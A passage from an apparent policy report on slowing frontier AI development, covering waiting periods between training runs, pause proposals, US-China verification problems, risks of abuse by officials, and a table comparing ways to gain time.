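The proposed waiting period would matter most during an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example of a minimum time between generations, each training run took three months and doubled software quality, so progress ran at one and a half times today's pace. Adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each generation to five or six months, making progress slightly slower than today, when software quality doubles every 4.5 months. To reach ten times today's pace with a 90-day wait, each generation would have to improve the software about 10,000-fold, compared with about a hundredfold without the wait.

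Companies could weaken the rule's effect by staggering the training of several models, making many improvements too small to trigger it, or continuing research with older models. But the calculation shows why a wait of a few months could prevent the most extreme acceleration, even though it would barely affect today's progress.

Fist and colleagues propose a looser kind of pacing. Regulators would identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The proposal would therefore give governments more time than an unchecked intelligence explosion would, but not necessarily more than they expect from current trends.

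Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project considers even Amodei's year or two far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with confidence how to align superhuman AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which would remove the deadline for as long as everyone obeyed it.

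### China and verification

If the United States paused alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months, it could gain at most about that much time before Chinese developers caught up, and less if the lead shrank for other reasons. Competition within the United States creates the same problem. While Anthropic delayed its next model, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

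Amodei proposes protecting the lead while slowing down. He supports limits on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft, and measures to stop competitors from copying models through their answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Laboratory security therefore helps make a slowdown possible, as well as protecting secrets. A country with a two-year lead can use some of that time to be cautious, but not if its newest model is stolen every few months. The same policies make an agreement harder, because China is unlikely to welcome a slowdown whose supporters also want to keep it behind. Alberto, in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Chinese response called the September essay a "Cold War playbook".

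An agreement would avoid this race if each side could check that the other was complying. Some experts compare the task to nuclear arms control, Fortune reported. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre running automated researchers may look from the outside much like one answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside a company can see more, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But China may not accept foreign evaluators in its laboratories, and American companies may fear that Chinese evaluators would steal their methods.

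Fist and colleagues recommend that government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, including test equipment and eventually a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what it does. They also want intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor a rival's computing power without its cooperation. Chan and colleagues propose preparing ways to pause particular AI research tasks inside a data centre, so that an agreement need not shut down everything else. They also say governments should work out whether and how to deter a rival from scaling up automated research, because a country that feared falling permanently behind might threaten to attack first.

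Governments need these tools before they can start a slowdown that depends on them. Preparing them takes time, so governments could use up much of their remaining lead time preparing to extend it. The new American and Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents is a start, but governments can't use it to check whether anybody is training a forbidden model.

### Who decides which company slows down?

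A power to slow AI companies could do harm even if every test worked. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. In Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan explains how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also argues that large companies with many lawyers could shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors.

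Events in the United States in 2026 support this worry. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules and little transparency. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over how it could use the company's models.

The best protection is to decide in advance what triggers the power. A law could set public thresholds, apply them to every company, have independent experts run the tests and let companies appeal to a court. This would make it harder to single out one developer, though appeals would slow an emergency order. Such a law would be hard to combine with the secret benchmark and unpublished framework that the administration has chosen.

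For now the administration does not want to slow down. According to Alberto, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But Trump could veto a law requiring a slowdown, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. A mandatory American slowdown before his term ends in January 2029 therefore probably needs his consent, a large bipartisan majority or a shock that changes enough minds.

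Companies can act sooner on their own, but each one that does risks losing customers and staff to those that do not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be better off slowing down together but each gains by going faster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the industry may have to control its pace so that society has time to "harden". Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support, so an administration that opposes a slowdown can obstruct even a voluntary one.

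Governments outside the United States and China have fewer options. A country without a frontier developer can't slow development much by restricting its own companies. It can still start reforms early, use AI to speed them up, and help develop methods for checking compliance with an agreement. Fist and colleagues recommend that countries with national AI institutes work together on these methods. Britain's early investment in testing would make this easier.

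### The three ways compared

| Way to gain time | Time gained | What must already exist | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start early | A month for each month of earlier work, and up to 14 of the 20 months for a small project | Money, legal authority and companies willing to take part | Wasted spending if superhuman AI is far off, and lost staff and concentrated power under a full lockdown | Fairly good on how long preparations take, weak on whether they would keep out a determined state |
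| Use AI in government | About 6 months for a large company and 9 for a small project, on invented assumptions | Tested models on secure networks, usable data, trained staff and finished buildings | Errors, new targets for spies and dependence on AI companies | Weak, because nobody has measured the effect on a whole security reform |
| Slow development | At most about 6 to 12 months for the United States alone before China catches up, and possibly years under an international agreement | Agreed thresholds, verification tools and political consent | Delayed benefits, a smaller lead over rivals and possible abuse of power | Weak, because no group of rival developers has yet carried out a verified slowdown |
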